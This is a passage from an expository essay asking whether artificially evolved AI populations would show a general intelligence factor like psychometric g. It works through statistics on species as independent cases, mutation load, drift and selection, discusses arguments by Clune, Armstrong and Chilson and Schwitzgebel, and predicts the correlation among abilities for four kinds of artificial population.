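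The premise seems stronger if one thinks of *g* as a mechanism that evolution must have built. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, accept *g* as a summary of test scores but doubt that it is a mechanism in the brain, partly because many of its reported links with brain measures replicate poorly. They conclude that AI researchers can't safely rely on the psychometric concept of *g* when designing a machine.

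### How many independent cases the animals provide

If the correlation came from evolution in general, it should appear in other species. On average it does, though weakly (0.185). But almost all the species tested so far are vertebrates, which inherited the same basic plan for building a brain, so a dozen of them may provide much less evidence than a dozen independent cases would.

Statisticians have a formula for this. If $n$ species resemble one another with a correlation of $\rho$ in how strongly their abilities go together, they are worth

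$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 12 species, that is 3.8 if $\rho$ is 0.2 and 1.8 if it is 0.5. With $\rho$ at 0.5, even a thousand species would be worth no more than two. Nobody knows the true value, but testing more mammals clearly has diminishing returns.

Species arguably don't inherit the correlation as they inherit a backbone. It has to arise separately in each one, because the mutations and upbringing that make mice differ from each other have nothing to do with dogs or magpies. But the effect of a mutation also depends on how brains grow, and related species share much of that. Vertebrates therefore provide many tests of whether the correlation survives a change of diet or habitat, but few of whether it survives a different kind of nervous system, which is the main difference between an animal and an evolved neural network.

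A positive manifold in a large sample of octopuses or bees would support the premise more than one in another rodent would. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that octopuses have a very different cognitive architecture from ours, although they too have to navigate, find food and mate. Among vertebrates, cleaner fish are a counterexample, since they showed no sign of a general factor.

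Most random changes to a working brain or program seem to be harmful, however it evolved. But these changes make abilities correlate only if the abilities share parts, which evolution doesn't guarantee.

### How artificial evolution differs from biological evolution

Artificial evolution is evolution in a minimal sense. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that variation, heredity and selection are enough for evolution. They also list many differences between evolution in nature and in computers, several of which could change the correlation between abilities. The last column of the table gives the likely effect in the artificial population.

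| | Animals | Typical artificial evolution | Likely effect on the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome size | Thousands of genes that affect the brain | Often tens to thousands of numbers | Varies more by chance |
| Mutation | Mostly neutral or slightly harmful | The experimenter sets the rate and size | More positive in well-adapted agents |
| Recombination | Usually two parents | One, two or many parents | With one parent, depends more on differences between families |
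| Development | Brains grow under the influence of genes and surroundings | Usually a simple formula turns the genome into a network | Fewer effects shared between tasks |
| Lifetime learning | Common | Often absent | No mutual support between skills |
| Population diversity | Often large populations spread over space | Small populations of fixed size, in which any two agents can pair | Variation runs out sooner |
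| Selection | Many pressures, usually weak on any one trait | Strong, on a score fixed in advance | Lower, and negative if there are enough trade-offs |

Genome size matters because chance effects average out over many genes. Suppose $n$ variants have equally large effects on two tasks, and each affects them in the same direction or in opposite directions at random. The genetic correlation will typically be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ above or below zero, which is 0.01 with 10,000 variants and 0.32 with ten. If only ten variants remain in a small artificial population, the correlation could easily be clearly positive in one run and clearly negative in the next.

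Mutations in animals are mostly harmful or neutral because animals are already well adapted. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that a random mutation is less likely to help the closer an organism is to its optimum. For example, suppose a genome consists of 50 numbers with one best setting, and each mutation moves the genome one unit in a random direction. About 36% of mutations improve the genome when it is ten units from the best setting, but almost none do when it is one unit away.

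Now suppose two tasks have different best settings, each ten units from an agent's genome and in unrelated directions. A mutation then improves performance on both tasks or harms both about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so mutations should produce almost no correlation. But if a single genome is close to the best setting for both tasks, nearly every mutation harms both. Mutation load should therefore make abilities correlate much more in well-adapted agents than in early ones, provided that one genome can be good at both tasks.

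Development and learning can also link abilities. A gene that controls how nerve cells grow can affect many brain regions, whereas a number in an artificial genome often sets a single connection. That connection can still affect several tasks if they use the same network. Eiben and Smith describe algorithms that add lifetime learning. Some of these write what an agent has learned back into its genome, which natural evolution can't do directly. With these algorithms, if agents practised different tasks, their offspring would inherit different skills, and the families could become specialists.

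ASU News' *Cyber-evolution* (2021) says that artificial evolution tends to apply strong selection to small populations, where neutral processes such as genetic drift (random changes in how common a variant is) matter less. Strong selection does outweigh drift for variants that affect fitness, but variants that don't affect fitness disappear faster in a small population. With 100 agents that each carry one copy of every gene, drift alone removes half of this neutral diversity in about 69 generations, compared with about 14,000 generations in a breeding population of 10,000 people.

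Selection in the earlier robot example was also strong. If the program picks the better of two random robots as a parent and scores follow a bell curve, parents average 0.56 standard deviations above the population mean in every generation. Selection on any single trait in wild animals is usually much weaker.

The best defence of the premise is that biology and computing have already produced some of the same results. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, lists several phenomena that researchers discovered separately in both fields, including genetic robustness, a genome's ability to withstand mutations. So some consequences of evolution don't depend on DNA or living cells. Experimenters could also make artificial evolution more like natural evolution by adding development, learning, recombination and a large population.

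But a positive correlation would then follow from those choices, and artificial evolution with other choices would produce zero or a negative correlation. This is the weakest part of the argument. The argument supports a prediction about artificial populations that resemble animals in the relevant ways, but not about artificial evolution in general.

### Breadth and correlation in arguments about AI

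Several well-known disagreements about general intelligence in machines seem to bear on this prediction, but they are mostly about breadth.

Clune proposes *AI-generating algorithms*, which would produce general AI by automatically searching for better network designs, ways of learning and training environments. The search wouldn't have to be evolutionary, but evolution is his evidence that such a process can work, because it produced the human mind. He acknowledges that evolution needed an unfathomable amount of computation to do so. We also know of only one planet where this happened, so we can't tell how often such a process would succeed.

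Clune doesn't suggest selecting agents for high IQ scores. He cites an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine trying to breed human-level intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. All the bacteria would fail, so selection would have no differences in score to act on. For the same reason, scores on different tests would show no correlation.

All of this concerns how broad an agent's abilities could become. Clune also expects different runs to produce different kinds of intelligence, but the agents' abilities within any one run could still be strongly correlated.

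Armstrong thinks general intelligence is possible but may be much harder to achieve than people assume. Computers mastered chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without it, and combining specialised systems may be difficult. He imagines minds with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. A mind's power is the product of the three scores. Suppose the following minds take equal effort to build:

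| Mind | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. One reader objected that humans can specialise in fields such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never produced a specialised intelligence. If generalists were so inefficient, this ability would need another explanation. Armstrong accepts that human intelligence has been very successful, but he doubts that evolution is a good guide here.

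His main argument is about breadth, but in the example all the correlations across the three minds are also negative, averaging −0.49, because each mind took the same effort to build. If some builders put in much more effort than others, the correlations could become positive, as in the resource model.

Armstrong separates the two ideas, noting that *g* is a correlation among human abilities, not competence in every domain. A commenter on the post attributes this correlation to specialised parts of the mind that happen to vary together, and says it need not exist in AI systems. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether any particular population will show the correlation.

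Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. There are countless goals and environments, and any way of weighting them into a single score is arbitrary. They also say performance on IQ-style puzzles correlates with some other abilities in one species at best, so a machine that does well on these puzzles may lack the abilities we would expect in a person who did equally well.

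This is a sensible warning against judging a machine by one test. But a strange profile of abilities is compatible with any correlation. Suppose three agents score 80, 90 and 100 at arithmetic and 5, 10 and 15 at recognising objects. All three profiles are very odd by human standards, but the two abilities correlate perfectly among the agents. Abilities fail to correlate across a population only if its members' profiles differ from one another.

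Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from test batteries. Their case against a single scale doesn't depend on this claim, because even a strong general factor leaves a lot of variation that a single number can't represent.

### Predictions for four artificial populations

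Since artificial evolution can produce very different populations, it makes more sense to predict the correlation for each kind separately.

| Population | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|
| Near-clones after strong selection | About zero in ordinary testing |
| One shared network under constant mutation | Positive |
| Separate modules with equal resources | Zero or slightly negative |
| Lineages specialised to different niches | Negative between tasks from different niches |

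When strong selection lets one successful genome take over, its descendants are almost identical, and most of the difference between their scores is luck. Suppose stable differences account for 5% of the variance in scores on each task, and abilities truly correlate at 0.5. The observed correlation will be only 0.025. Testing every agent 100 times as much would raise that share to 84% and the observed correlation to 0.42. The true correlation could just as well be negative if the remaining differences mostly involve trade-offs. The prediction of zero therefore applies to the correlation a typical test would detect.

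If a population mutates constantly, and its agents are well adapted and use the same network connections for every task, new mutations should usually harm several tasks together. Suppose that of every 100 equally large mutations, 50 harm both of two tasks, 20 harm only the first, 20 harm only the second, and 10 help one and harm the other. The mutations that harm both tasks add 50 units of covariance and the trade-offs subtract 10, leaving 40. Each task has a variance of 80, so the correlation is 40/80, or 0.5. It would become negative only if trade-offs outnumbered mutations that harm both tasks, which is more likely under strong selection on total performance.

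**Separate modules with equal resources.** Each task has its own module, and every agent has the same total number of connections to divide among its modules. Mutations damage one module at a time, so if all agents divide their connections the same way, the correlation between tasks should be about zero. If they divide them differently, the correlation should be negative, but only slightly when there are many tasks. With ten tasks, if half the variance in each came from how agents divided their connections and half from independent damage to the modules, the average correlation would be about −0.06, which is easy to mistake for zero.

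Abilities that correlate positively within each lineage can correlate negatively when lineages specialised to different niches are pooled. Suppose one lineage gathers hidden food and averages 8 on a memory task and 4 on a tracking task. Another chases moving prey and averages 4 on the memory task and 8 on the tracking task. Within each lineage, the standard deviation is 1 on both tasks, and the abilities correlate at +0.5. If we pool equal numbers from the two lineages, the correlation is −0.7, because the difference between the lineages outweighs the positive correlation within each. Tasks that are useful in the same niche should still correlate positively.

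The negative correlation also depends on the lineages being about equally capable overall. If the hunters had larger networks that raised their average on each task by five points, to 9 and 13, the pooled correlation would be about +0.53, even though each lineage would still be specialised.
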